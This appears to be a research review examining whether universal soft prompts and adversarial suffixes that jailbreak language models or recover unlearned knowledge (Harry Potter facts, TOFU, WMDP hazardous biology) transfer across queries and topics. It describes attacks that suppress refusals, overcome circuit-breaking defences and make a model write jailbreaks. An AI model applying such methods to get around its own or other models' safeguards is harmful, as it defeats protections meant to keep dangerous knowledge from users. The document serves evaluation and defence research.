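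The best control is probably a model that never learned the facts. The researcher optimises a soft prompt on this model with the same training queries and tests it on the same held-out ones. If the control model does as well as the unlearned model, guessing or leakage explains the success, but if it does much worse, the unlearned model must have kept some of the knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran this control for per-query soft prompts, using the original Llama 2, and it did as well as the unlearned model.

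### Counting soft tokens

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, also counts soft tokens, but to measure how accessible a behaviour is to a model. The idea is that a behaviour which takes one soft token is natural to the model, while one which takes hundreds is remote. Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on a task with data $D$ when the soft prompt has $n$ tokens. The "conditional distance" is the smallest number of tokens that brings the loss down to a threshold $T$:

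$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}.$$

Where no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for the point at which more tokens stop helping.

The number of soft tokens that helped differed greatly between tasks. Four were enough to make even a model with 70 million parameters repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. Performance at finding a path through a small grid improved up to roughly 16 tokens. Performance at predicting chess moves improved up to about 512, but even then the models struggled to produce legal moves.

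Nordby also tried to undo chat training with a soft prompt, as a stand-in for a jailbreak. The chat version of a small model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text than the version before chat training, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. A 64-token soft prompt lowered the chat version's loss to 2.294. But the same method also lowered the earlier version's loss, to 2.285, so part of the gain came from adapting to the new text.

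Nordby optimises one soft prompt over a whole range of examples and computes the loss on data that the optimiser hasn't seen. A soft prompt can't store the right chess move for every position it might be tested on, and the wide gap between repetition and chess suggests that the number of soft tokens needed reflects something about the task. Chen and colleagues found that three soft tokens were enough whether or not the model knew the answer, but they optimised each soft prompt to produce one fixed string, so their result doesn't rule out this measure.

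The measure still has a weaker form of this problem. If ten soft tokens can hold 400 random characters, several hundred can probably hold a lot of instruction. A soft prompt that long may teach the model the task instead of revealing an ability it already has. Nordby suspects something similar in the chess results, where the extra tokens seem to have improved surface features such as move format.

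The count also depends on how well the optimiser did, so it is only an upper limit on the number needed. Nordby stopped most runs before they had converged, and some models ended up worse at repeating a five-token string than a nine-token one. When Chen and colleagues ran the optimiser for longer, they needed one or two soft tokens instead of three.

For transfer within a concept, the informative count would be the number of soft tokens at which success on held-out queries stops rising. This number would have to be compared between an unlearned model and a model that never learned the facts, which neither Nordby nor Chen and colleagues did.

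## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

A soft prompt acts on a query mainly through attention, and the arithmetic of an attention layer gives a first reason to expect transfer.

### What a prefix does to an attention layer

In an attention layer, each position receives a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on. Take one such position, and let $x_j$ be the vector that query token $j$ contributes to it. The layer computes a score $z_j$ for each token, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average $t$:

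$$w_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad t=\sum_j w_j x_j .$$

Now put a single learned vector before the query. It has a score $z_0$, contributes a vector $v$, and takes this share of the attention:

$$a=\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The numerators for the query tokens stay the same, but their common denominator grows. Each old weight $w_j$ therefore shrinks to $(1-a)\,w_j$, and the output becomes

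$$t'=(1-a)\,t+a\,v.$$

This derivation comes from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by Petrov, Torr and Bibi. Suppose a query has two tokens with attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the prefix takes half of the attention. The shares fall to 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token still counts 1.5 times as much as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. If the tokens have values of 10 and 0, and the prefix has a value of −2, the output moves from 6 to 2.

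The prefix pulls the output for every query towards the same vector $v$. The query affects only the strength of the pull, through $a$. If the pull turns a refusal into an answer for one query, it should move the outputs for other queries in the same direction. So the formula gives a reason to expect transfer, but no reason to expect more of it between queries about the same concept.

With a longer prefix, $v$ becomes a weighted average of several vectors, and the weights can depend on the query. However, Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes these weights hardly changed between inputs. They suspect that each vector must both attract attention and supply the right contribution, and that these requirements conflict.

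A prefix's effect can vary even less between queries at the formatting tokens that end the user's turn. These tokens are the same for every query, and Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction there. In the first layer, the attention score between such a token and a prefix vector can't depend on the query (ignoring differences in position), so even a long prefix shifts every query in the same direction at these tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses this separation to show that if two inputs to a one-layer transformer end in the same token, most pairs of outputs are unreachable with a prompt of any length. Earlier, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructed datasets that no prompt could make a single layer memorise.

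### Drawing out skills the model already has

If a prefix can't redirect attention among the query tokens, it should be able to bring out existing skills but not teach skills that need new attention patterns. Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers, including one that sorted ten digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85 percent. When they trained only a prefix for the same task, it scored zero, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

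Another transformer had learned four tasks in equal parts: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix learned for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90 and 98 percent and lowered accuracy on the other three to almost zero. Each prefix worked on digit sequences in general, so this is a small example of transfer across queries.

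A chat model that can either answer or refuse may be similar. If answering is a single skill, a soft prompt that selects it should work for every concept. But unlearning might have made correct answers about Harry Potter a separate skill, which a soft prompt could select without affecting anything else. The attention formula describes the soft prompt's pull, but the effect of that pull depends on how training has organised the model's skills.

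A prefix can also combine skills. In a 40-layer version of the four-task model, prefixes of ten vectors reached 93 percent on sorting and then adding one, which the model had never been trained on as a single task. They reached only 1 percent on counting how often each digit occurs, which required a new skill. The number of parameters in the prefix does not fully explain this failure, because in a four-layer model a small change to the weights reached 92 percent on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of free parameters scored zero.

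Petrov and colleagues conclude from successful jailbreak prompts that safety training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them. The weight edits by Arditi and colleagues also suggest this. But the theoretical support comes from toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found apply to large models.

### Deeper layers and soft prompts at the input

The formula compares a layer's output with and without a prefix, assuming that the query tokens enter the layer unchanged. That assumption holds only for the first layer. The prefix changes the first layer's output at the query positions, and the second layer computes its attention scores from the changed vectors. Two query tokens with attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in the second layer without the prefix might have shares of 0.2 and 0.3 with it, a change in ratio that no prefix could cause in the first layer.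 Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is still restricted in a simplified two-layer model. The prefix can add terms to the second layer's attention score that depend on one token at a time, but it can only rescale the part that depends on both tokens together. It is hard to say what this restriction rules out in a model with many layers and nonlinear steps between them.

The prefixes in these experiments also set learned vectors at every layer, whereas a soft prompt sets them only at the input. Such a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, so the limits on prefixes also apply to soft prompts. But a soft prompt may not be able to match the prefixes' successes, because these may depend on an effect in a deep layer that no input vector can produce.

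Suffixes weaken the argument further. Vectors placed after the query can take in information about it, so from the second layer on, their contribution $v$ may differ from query to query. Petrov and colleagues therefore exclude soft prompts placed after the input from their result, and Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts of this kind. It is unclear how much information about the query such vectors take in. In *All You Need is One*, Liu, Liang and colleagues examined a model whose learned prompt vectors could draw on the whole input, and found that the vectors mostly attended to one another. But that model discards the vectors after each layer, so any information they took in about the input would be of little use. A suffix that stays in place through all the layers might behave differently.

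Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function, given a long enough prefix. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recalls that he set out to find a fundamental limit on prompting and eventually proved himself wrong.

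The two results are compatible. A prefix can't change how a query token divides its attention among the *other query tokens*, but different query tokens can divide their attention among the *prefix vectors* differently:

$$t'=\Big(1-\sum_j a_j\Big)\,t+\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where every share $a_j$ may depend on the query. With two prefix vectors, a question about Potions could put most of its attention on one and a question about Quidditch on the other. The two questions would then get different pulls.

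*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that this works even in a single attention layer with random weights. In its construction, each prompt vector stores an example input and its desired output. For a new input, the layer averages the stored outputs, giving the most weight to the nearest examples. A soft prompt that worked like this would transfer to queries close to its examples and have little effect on distant ones. If the model represents queries about the same concept close together, transfer would be concept-specific even though all concepts share one refusal mechanism.

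This kind of prompt needs many vectors. If inputs vary along $d$ dimensions, the squared error in Hsu and Lai's bound falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for a prompt of $n$ vectors, even for the smoothest functions they consider. With ten dimensions, halving the squared error takes 64 times as many vectors. A typical soft prompt is probably too short to work this way on its own, although a trained model could perform part of the computation itself.

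Other proofs go further but are less realistic. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is one finite transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) points out that several results of this kind rely on specially constructed models. Meyer and colleagues make the same criticism and calculate that one earlier construction would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two input–output pairs. Petrov considers it an open question whether ordinary training produces models with such abilities. So the later theory allows a soft prompt to treat every query differently, but gives little reason to expect that a prompt of 20 vectors would do so.

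### How much a soft prompt can hold

A soft prompt of 20 vectors, for a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trainable numbers, or about 0.001 percent of the parameter count of a seven-billion-parameter model. A prompt this small may not have room for a separate trick for each query, in which case it would have to rely on something the queries share.

Averaging the loss over several queries favours shared solutions. With ten training queries, a change to the soft prompt that lowers the loss on one query by 1, and doesn't affect the others, lowers the average by 0.1. A change that lowers the loss on every query by only 0.2 lowers the average twice as much, by 0.2.

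The same holds for the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to adjust each number. Write the gradient for query $i$ as a part $g$ that all the queries share plus a part $e_i$ of its own:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g+e_i)=g+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i.$$

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. If the individual parts are unrelated and similar in size, they partly cancel, and their average is about $1/\sqrt N$ times as large as one of them, or roughly a third for ten queries and a tenth for a hundred. But averaging doesn't remove the individual parts, so once the optimiser has exhausted what the queries share, it can lower the loss further only by memorising the individual queries.

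A 20-token soft prompt may well have room to store separate information for each of ten queries. Although far fewer than the model's parameters, its 81,920 numbers are many for ten queries. In the random-string experiments by Chen and colleagues, ten soft tokens held over 400 characters. At that rate, 20 would hold about 800, or 80 per query.

Those experiments had no query, so the soft prompt didn't have to produce different strings for different questions. Petrov and colleagues describe a specially built transformer in which a single vector can produce a different reply to each query. The vector is a lookup table that holds, for each possible one-token query, a number encoding the reply. If there are three possible queries and training uses only two, the third number never affects the loss. The soft prompt could then answer both training queries perfectly and still fail on the third. The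 researchers add that trained transformers don't work like this, but the example shows that a low training loss and a small soft prompt don't imply transfer.

Meyer and colleagues prove that, for transformers in general, the number of input–output pairs a prompt can make the model memorise grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. This bound doesn't imply that a soft prompt within it will generalise. It also matters less for jailbreaks than for unlearned facts, because each fact has its own answer, while the targets for harmful requests are usually similar compliant openings that one effect can produce.

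A textbook result from learning theory shows how far a parameter count is from a guarantee. Suppose $B$ bits are enough to write down the soft prompt, and the researcher draws $N$ training queries at random from the queries about a concept. Then, with 95 percent probability, the within-concept gap $G$, the success lost on new queries about the same concept, is at most

$$G\le\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln 20}{2N}}.$$

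At 16 bits per number, the soft prompt takes about 1.3 million bits. For ten training queries the bound is 213, which is uninformative because success rates lie between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 45 million queries. With a hundred queries, even a bound of 0.2 requires a soft prompt that fits into about seven bits, or 128 possible settings.

Seven bits would be enough if soft prompts differed only in how strongly they pulled in one fixed direction. The capacity argument therefore works best when something else, such as the attention formula, already limits what a soft prompt can do. If the bound is large, the soft prompt's size gives no reason for confidence that it will work on new queries, though it still may.

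Even a small bound would cover only new queries drawn in the same way as the training queries. If the training queries were all about fraud, the bound would not apply to queries about malware, no matter how many training queries there were. Counting parameters can therefore support, at most, transfer within a concept.

### A margin model of refusal

Transfer can look concept-specific even when all concepts share one refusal mechanism. In a simple example with invented numbers, a model gives each query a refusal score and refuses if the score is above 0. A soft prompt lowers every score by 3.5, regardless of the query's subject.

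Three queries about concept A have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The soft prompt lowers these to −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, so all three succeed. Three queries about concept B have scores of 2, 4 and 6, which become −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so only one succeeds. Every score falls by 3.5, and the success rates differ only because the queries about B start with higher scores on average. A researcher who optimised the soft prompt on A would see 100 percent success on A and 33 percent on B, and might well call it concept-specific. The success rates without a soft prompt don't reveal the difference in starting scores, because the model refuses all six queries.

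The model assumes that every score falls by the same amount, which isn't what the attention formula predicts. Suppose the refusal score $s$ is the component of a layer's output along the refusal direction $r$, and let $c=r\cdot v$ be the prefix's own component along $r$. Then

$$s'=(1-a)\,s+a\,c,$$

and the query succeeds if $s<-ac/(1-a)$. With $a=0.5$ and $c=-3.5$, the threshold is 3.5 again. High scores fall further than low ones, but the same four queries succeed. The conclusion survives as long as the prefix takes a similar share of the attention for every query.

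### Separate refusal features and the reverse test

In a rival model, each concept has its own refusal feature, and a query's refusal score depends only on the feature for its concept. A soft prompt optimised on queries about concept A lowers their scores. Training does not select for any effect on the feature for concept B, because no training query's score depends on it. The prompt would therefore jailbreak all the queries about A and none of those about B.

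In a noisy experiment, this result would be hard to distinguish from the 33 percent in the shared model. Optimising on B and testing on A would separate the two cases. In the shared model, a soft prompt that succeeds on all the B queries has to lower the scores by more than 6. If it lowers them by 6.5, the A scores become −5.5, −4.5 and −3.5, so all the A queries succeed too. With separate features, the soft prompt lowers only the B scores, and the model still refuses every A query.

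The shared model also makes a more general prediction. A soft prompt that lowers every score by $d$ succeeds on exactly the queries whose scores are below $d$. Of any two soft prompts, the stronger therefore succeeds on every query that the weaker does. In the transfer matrix, its row must be at least as high in every column. The shared model is in trouble if each soft prompt does better than the other on its own concept:

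$$M_{AA}>M_{BA}\quad\text{and}\quad M_{BB}>M_{AB}.$$

Both inequalities compare two soft prompts on the same queries, so differences in difficulty between the concepts can't produce this pattern. However, the gaps between the two prompts must be larger than sampling error, and each prompt must succeed on its own concept.

The reverse test is less decisive if refusal features overlap. Suppose a soft prompt lowers the scores for the other concept by 70 percent as much as those for its own. The one optimised on A lowers the B scores by 2.45, and one B query succeeds. The one optimised on B lowers the A scores by 4.55, and all the A queries succeed. These are the same results as in the shared model:

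| Refusal mechanism | Optimised on A, tested on A | Optimised on A, tested on B | Optimised on B, tested on A | Optimised on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared score | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Separate features | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Features that overlap by 70 percent | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Success in both directions therefore rules out fully separate features, but the features could still be partly separate. To detect partial overlap, a researcher would have to measure how far the scores move, because success rates only show whether the scores cross the threshold.

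A failed reverse test can mislead too. In the attention formula with $c=-3.5$, if the prefix takes half of the attention for queries about A but only a fifth for queries about B, the threshold for B drops to about 0.9 and none of the B queries succeed. If a soft prompt optimised on B has the opposite bias, the matrix will look just like the one for separate features, although there is only one refusal score. The soft prompts would still be concept-specific in their effect, but the specificity would come from how strongly queries attend to them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the model's attention and activations.

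## Experiments with soft prompts on language models

The most direct evidence comes from Schwinn and colleagues, who optimised universal soft prompts and tested them on held-out queries. They used harmful requests on many subjects, questions about Harry Potter, and the invented facts in TOFU. The experiments on harmful requests changed between the preprint and the 2024 NeurIPS version, but the results on unlearned models stayed the same.

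### Mixed harmful requests

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 1, 5 or 20 vectors on half of 520 harmful requests and tested them on the other half, using four open models with seven billion parameters each. At least one of about 20 successive versions of the soft prompt succeeded on between 98.1 and 99.6 percent of requests. The final version alone succeeded on between 67.3 and 98.1 percent.

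The final version's results varied most on Llama 2 (success rates in percent):

| Requests used in optimisation | Tested on | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same requests | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Half | The other half | 90.8 | 67.3 | 79.6 |
| A quarter | The other three quarters | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |

Success was much lower on new requests than on the ones used in optimisation with 20 vectors, but no lower with one vector. This fits the capacity argument, since 20 vectors have more room for the details of particular requests. However, the five-vector results are erratic, and the preprint gives only one value per setting, so some of the pattern may be noise.

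The one-vector soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the requests worked on about 350 of the 390 others. A single vector seems unlikely to hold a separate trick for each subject, so this result favours a shared mechanism. But it doesn't test transfer between concepts, because randomly splitting a mixed collection puts most subjects, and many near-identical requests, in both the training and test sets. It shows that one soft prompt can work on many subjects after training on many subjects, but one optimised only on fraud might do much worse on malware.

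The results for two of the four models are also weak evidence about refusals, because Llama Guard is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and this version of Mistral is a base model without refusal training. The preprint's tables don't include success rates without a soft prompt, so we can't tell how often these models would have complied anyway.

Twelve requests never worked on Mistral, and eleven of them were about illegal drugs. This is probably a fault of the judge rather than a sign that the concept resists the attack. The twelfth request asked how to evade taxes *legally*, and all twelve contain the letters "legal". If the preprint's list of refusal phrases included a word like "illegal", the judge would have rejected any answer that repeated the request. Twelve failures out of 520 also give a success rate of 97.7 percent, which is exactly what the universal soft prompts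 scored on Mistral at every length.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Schwinn and colleagues also compared soft prompts with fine-tuning on Llama 2. In the preprint, a soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the requests reached a 93.6 percent success rate on the rest, while fine-tuning reached 88.8 percent. The soft prompt reached that rate partway through optimisation. By the last step, the rates for this split were between 66.9 and 89.7 percent, so the soft prompt's advantage depends on when optimisation stops.

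The choice of data also favoured the soft prompt. It was optimised on requests from the same collection as the test requests, including near-copies of some of them, whereas the fine-tuning data were 100 conversations from a different source. The experiment still shows that an attacker can do about as well without changing the weights as by changing them.

For the published version, the researchers switched to HarmBench, which has fewer near-identical requests, and to a trained model as the judge. Universal soft prompts optimised on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6 percent of the other half for Llama 2. They reached 97.5 and 96.25 percent on two models trained with circuit breaking, a defence meant to disrupt a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. These last two figures are consistent with 78 and 77 successes out of 80. The paper reports cumulative rates unless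 it states otherwise, so a single version of the soft prompt may have succeeded less often.

Fine-tuning scored 88.8 percent in both the preprint and the published version, although the requests, the split and the judge had all changed. An identical score would be unlikely after those changes, so the researchers may have carried the figure over from the preprint. The soft prompts' success on held-out requests doesn't depend on this figure.

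### What the attacked models wrote

Attacks could count as successful even if the answers were nonsense, so Schwinn and colleagues measured the answers' perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Answers given under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary answers on every model, so the soft prompts did not generally make the text less fluent, although repetitive text can also have low perplexity. Toxicity rose significantly on Llama 2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama. Either Vicuna already gave many toxic answers, or the toxicity classifier missed harmful content that wasn't abusive.

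Another result suggests that a soft prompt can work on requests outside its training set. The researchers optimised a soft prompt on half of HarmBench, then asked the attacked model, Llama 2, to write jailbreaks for the other half. Llama 2 normally declined, but it complied when given the soft prompt, and its jailbreaks worked for 43.6 percent of the unseen requests. Writing a jailbreak is a different task from answering a harmful request, so the soft prompt seems to have made the model more compliant in general.

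It is unclear whether the researchers supplied the start of the model's answer when they tested the soft prompts. According to both versions of the paper, the model generated 100 tokens after the request, the soft prompt *and the target*, which is the compliant opening used in optimisation. If this is literally true, the model only had to continue that opening, and some of the success would be due to it. For other measures in the preprint, the researchers did check whether the model produced the opening itself. Testing the opening without the soft prompt would show how much the soft prompt adds.

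### Questions about Harry Potter

The Harry Potter experiment tests transfer within a single concept. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 55 questions and checked them by hand. The original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5 percent), while the version trained to forget the novels answered two (3.6 percent). When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

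The optimiser ran for 100 steps, and the researchers collected an answer at each one. They also collected answers from the model's earlier layers. A language model normally picks its next token from the last layer's activations, but the same calculation can turn an earlier layer's activations into a token. In a "multi-layer" attack, the model writes its answer as usual, and the researchers record the token each earlier layer would have picked at each point in the answer. With 32 layers and 100 versions of the soft prompt, there are 3,200 answers to each question that could contain the right keyword, though the first 16 layers never produced it.

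Each cell in the results below gives two cumulative success rates, in percent. The first counts correct answers from any layer, and the second counts only those from the last layer.

| Soft prompt | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query | 25.5 / 20.0 | 21.8 / 16.4 | 20.0 / 14.5 |
| Universal, tested on the same questions | 30.9 / 25.5 | 30.9 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 16.4 |
| Universal, optimised on half, tested on the rest | 17.9 / 14.3 | 14.3 / 7.1 | 14.3 / 7.1 |
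| Universal, optimised on a quarter, tested on the rest | 28.6 / 23.8 | 16.7 / 9.5 | 16.7 / 7.1 |

The main result is 28.6 percent on held-out questions, close to the 30.9 percent on questions used in optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that soft prompts transfer within one topic, which may well be true, but this experiment does little to establish it.

The 28.6 percent result is consistent with 12 correct answers out of 42, a sample small enough that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 44 percent. This result is also the highest of the twelve held-out results in the table, which average 14.8 percent, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. The same one-vector attack, optimised on half of the questions instead of a quarter, produced only five correct answers out of 28.

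The choice of baseline matters even more. All twelve results are above the 3.6 percent that the unlearned model scored with one attempt at each question. A fairer baseline is the 27.8 percent it reached with 100 sampled answers per question. That was the best result from five settings of the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The preprint gives 23.6 percent at the ordinary temperature of 1. Sampling used only the last layer, where the best soft prompt scored 23.8 percent on held-out questions. By this measure, the soft prompt did no better than asking the unlearned model 100 times without one.

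Soft prompts do better when individual attempts are counted. The preprint reports that 9.7 percent of attacked answers were correct, compared with 3.6 percent of sampled ones. However, the 9.7 percent covers only attempts in which the model gave the compliant opening, and the sampling ran at a high temperature, which makes each sampled answer less reliable. A fair test would give the attacked and unattacked models the same held-out questions, the same number of attempts and the same choice of layers.

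Comparing the attacked model's 30.9 percent with the original Llama 2's 34.5 percent is also misleading, because the original had only one attempt. The researchers got 38.2 percent from the unlearned model by combining soft prompts with repeated sampling. This doesn't mean that it knew more than the original, which would presumably also have done better with hundreds of attempts.

In their experiments, Schwinn and colleagues never tested a soft prompt on a different concept from the one it was optimised on. Their phrase "within one specific topic" therefore describes the scope of their tests and doesn't imply that the soft prompts would fail on other topics.

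### Why more optimisation can hurt

On Harry Potter, universal soft prompts did better than per-query ones at every length, even though a per-query prompt should have an advantage because the optimiser can fit it to a single question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the per-query prompts' weaker results to overfitting.

When the model is already likely to begin with a compliant opening, the optimiser can still lower the loss by making that opening more probable. This changes the vectors further and can make the rest of the answer worse. The researchers found that larger changes to the vectors were associated with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers.

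A universal soft prompt is less likely to go wrong in this way. A change that exploits a peculiarity of the question about Hagrid's spider may raise the loss on the other 54 questions, and the optimiser will then avoid it. Using fewer vectors also limits such changes, which would explain why one vector did at least as well as 20 in every row of the table.

Overfitting would also explain why soft prompts optimised on a quarter of the questions did better than those optimised on half, even though more data would normally be expected to help. The preprint suggests that less data meant fewer optimisation steps. But the difference between 28.6 and 17.9 percent is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The advantage of universal over per-query soft prompts is also small, at one to five questions out of 55. It appears in all six comparisons, but these are not independent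 because they use the same questions.

On harmful requests, more vectors sometimes helped. For per-query soft prompts on Llama 2, the preprint's cumulative success rate rose from 89.4 percent with one vector to 100 percent with 20. The difference from recovering facts is probably due to how success is judged. When answers are only checked for refusal phrases, almost any answer that starts by complying passes, even if the rest is damaged. But a correct answer about Hagrid's spider has to include the name Aragog. Overfitting to the opening is therefore more of a problem for recovering facts than for suppressing refusals.

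### Invented facts and book text

Schwinn and colleagues used two methods to make Llama 2 unlearn one percent of the invented facts in TOFU. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the chosen facts, and gradient difference does the same while training it to keep the others. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1.

Without an attack, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. Universal soft prompts raised these scores to 0.50–0.54 on the questions used in optimisation and 0.46–0.52 on held-out questions. The best held-out score, 0.52, came from optimising on a quarter of the questions. (The accompanying text gives the best held-out score as 0.41, which contradicts the table.) The number of vectors made little difference, unlike on Harry Potter.

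The small loss on held-out questions is good evidence that the soft prompt's effect transfers. Every question had the same target, which contained no facts, so the optimiser could not have learned the answers. It is less clear that the soft prompt recovered facts, because wrong answers with similar wording also score points. If unlearning had damaged the model's ability to write normal answers, a soft prompt that repaired this ability would raise the score on every question. Testing a model that never learned the facts would help show whether the soft prompt recovered them.

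The published paper adds an experiment on a Llama 3 model that had not undergone unlearning. The researchers optimised a universal soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, so that the model would continue from the first sentence of each pair to the second. On 100 new pairs, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The researchers describe this as extracting training data.

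The targets here were sentences from the book, so a soft prompt could pick up the characters' names, the past tense and the use of dialogue, all of which would raise word overlap on any page of the novel. A score of 0.22 is also far from reproducing the text. Comparing the soft prompt's effect on this book with its effect on another children's novel would help to separate memory of the book from imitation of its style, and would also test whether the soft prompt is specific to the concept.

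### Unlearned hazardous knowledge

Later studies tried universal prompts on models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge. They used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25 percent accuracy.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, optimised universal text prefixes on six questions that the original model, Zephyr-7B, had answered correctly and the protected model had not. Two of the protections were unlearning methods: RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on hazardous material, and NPO, which trains the model away from the hazardous answers. The third, DPO, trained the model to refuse such questions. These are the accuracies in percent:

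| Protection | Biology | Biology with prefix | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | | 42.6 | |
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 27.7 | 35.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 36.7 |

In biology, the prefixes restored about 50 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy. The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of only about 1.4 points, and training on six questions can't teach a prefix the answers to the rest. If biology counts as one concept, this is much stronger evidence of transfer within a concept than 12 correct answers about Harry Potter. The gains in cybersecurity were smaller, but the model also had less knowledge to recover.

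The result is relevant to soft prompts because the token embeddings of any text prefix form a soft prompt. So if a text prefix works on many questions, some soft prompt works at least as well, although an optimiser given only a few questions might not find it.

Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a model could score well without being able to hold a conversation. The highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore normal conversation. Other prefixes did, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

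Some of the gain might come from having any text before the question. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) includes a suitable control, in which several unlearned models received WMDP biology questions preceded by random filler text in English, Hindi or Latin.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used learned vectors in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They produced 65 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, nearly all of them with their own runs of eight unlearning methods. The same line of instructions preceded each biology question, and the researchers optimised limited changes to that line's embeddings on 64 questions, so the resulting soft prompt had to stay fairly close to real text. They made all their attacks universal so that success would reflect the model's knowledge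 rather than an answer forced by the optimiser, the problem Chen and colleagues found with per-query soft prompts.

The original model answered 70 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the best version from each unlearning method answered between 24 and 32 percent. These versions reached between 27 and 39 percent under the strongest text attack, and between 36 and 71 percent under the strongest attack that altered embeddings, activations or weights. The second group includes fine-tuning, which was especially effective, so its top scores can't be credited to soft prompts. Across the 65 models, those more vulnerable to learned embeddings also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, which suggests that both kinds of attack exploit some of the same weaknesses. But this correlation compares attacks on one field of knowledge, so it doesn't show that a soft prompt for biology would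 work on anything else.

The two studies also show how much a low score can depend on the attack. The best text attack by Che and colleagues raised accuracy on their RMU model by 8 points, while the attack by Łucki and colleagues raised it by 24 points on theirs. The underlying models were different, but Łucki and colleagues had also adapted their attack to RMU. If a universal prompt fails on new questions, the model may have lost the knowledge, or the optimiser may have missed a prompt that works.

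## Cross-topic tests with text suffixes and fine-tuned models

Schwinn and colleagues never tested a soft prompt on a different concept, but other researchers have run cross-topic tests with text suffixes and fine-tuned models. On models vulnerable to these attacks, an attack optimised on one kind of harm often succeeds on others, although sharing a topic may help.

### Do suffixes work better on similar requests?

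Ball and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on four open chat models (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna) with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they optimised 100 text suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which made 990,000 trials per model. A language model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65 percent of them.

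Each trial pairs a source request, on which Ball and colleagues optimised the suffix, with a target request, on which they tested it. If sharing a topic helps, suffixes should succeed more often on targets that resemble their source. To measure resemblance, they represented each request as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They did this once with the attacked model's activations and once with vectors from a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

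They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ that a trial succeeds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta x+u_{\text{target}}+v_{\text{source}}+w_{\text{suffix}}.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and $x$ is the similarity of the two requests, in standard deviations from the average. The last three terms account for some targets being easier to jailbreak, some sources producing better suffixes, and some suffixes being stronger than others from the same source. Without them, a few very strong suffixes could distort the estimated effect of similarity. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$ if everything else stays the same.

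Ball and colleagues also ran the regression with other predictors in place of similarity. The most successful was the "suffix push", which is how far the suffix moves a request's activation away from refusal. With $r$ for the refusal direction and $a$ for the activations, as before, and $s$ for the suffix, the push is

$$\Delta = a(q)\cdot r - a(q\,\|\,s)\cdot r .$$

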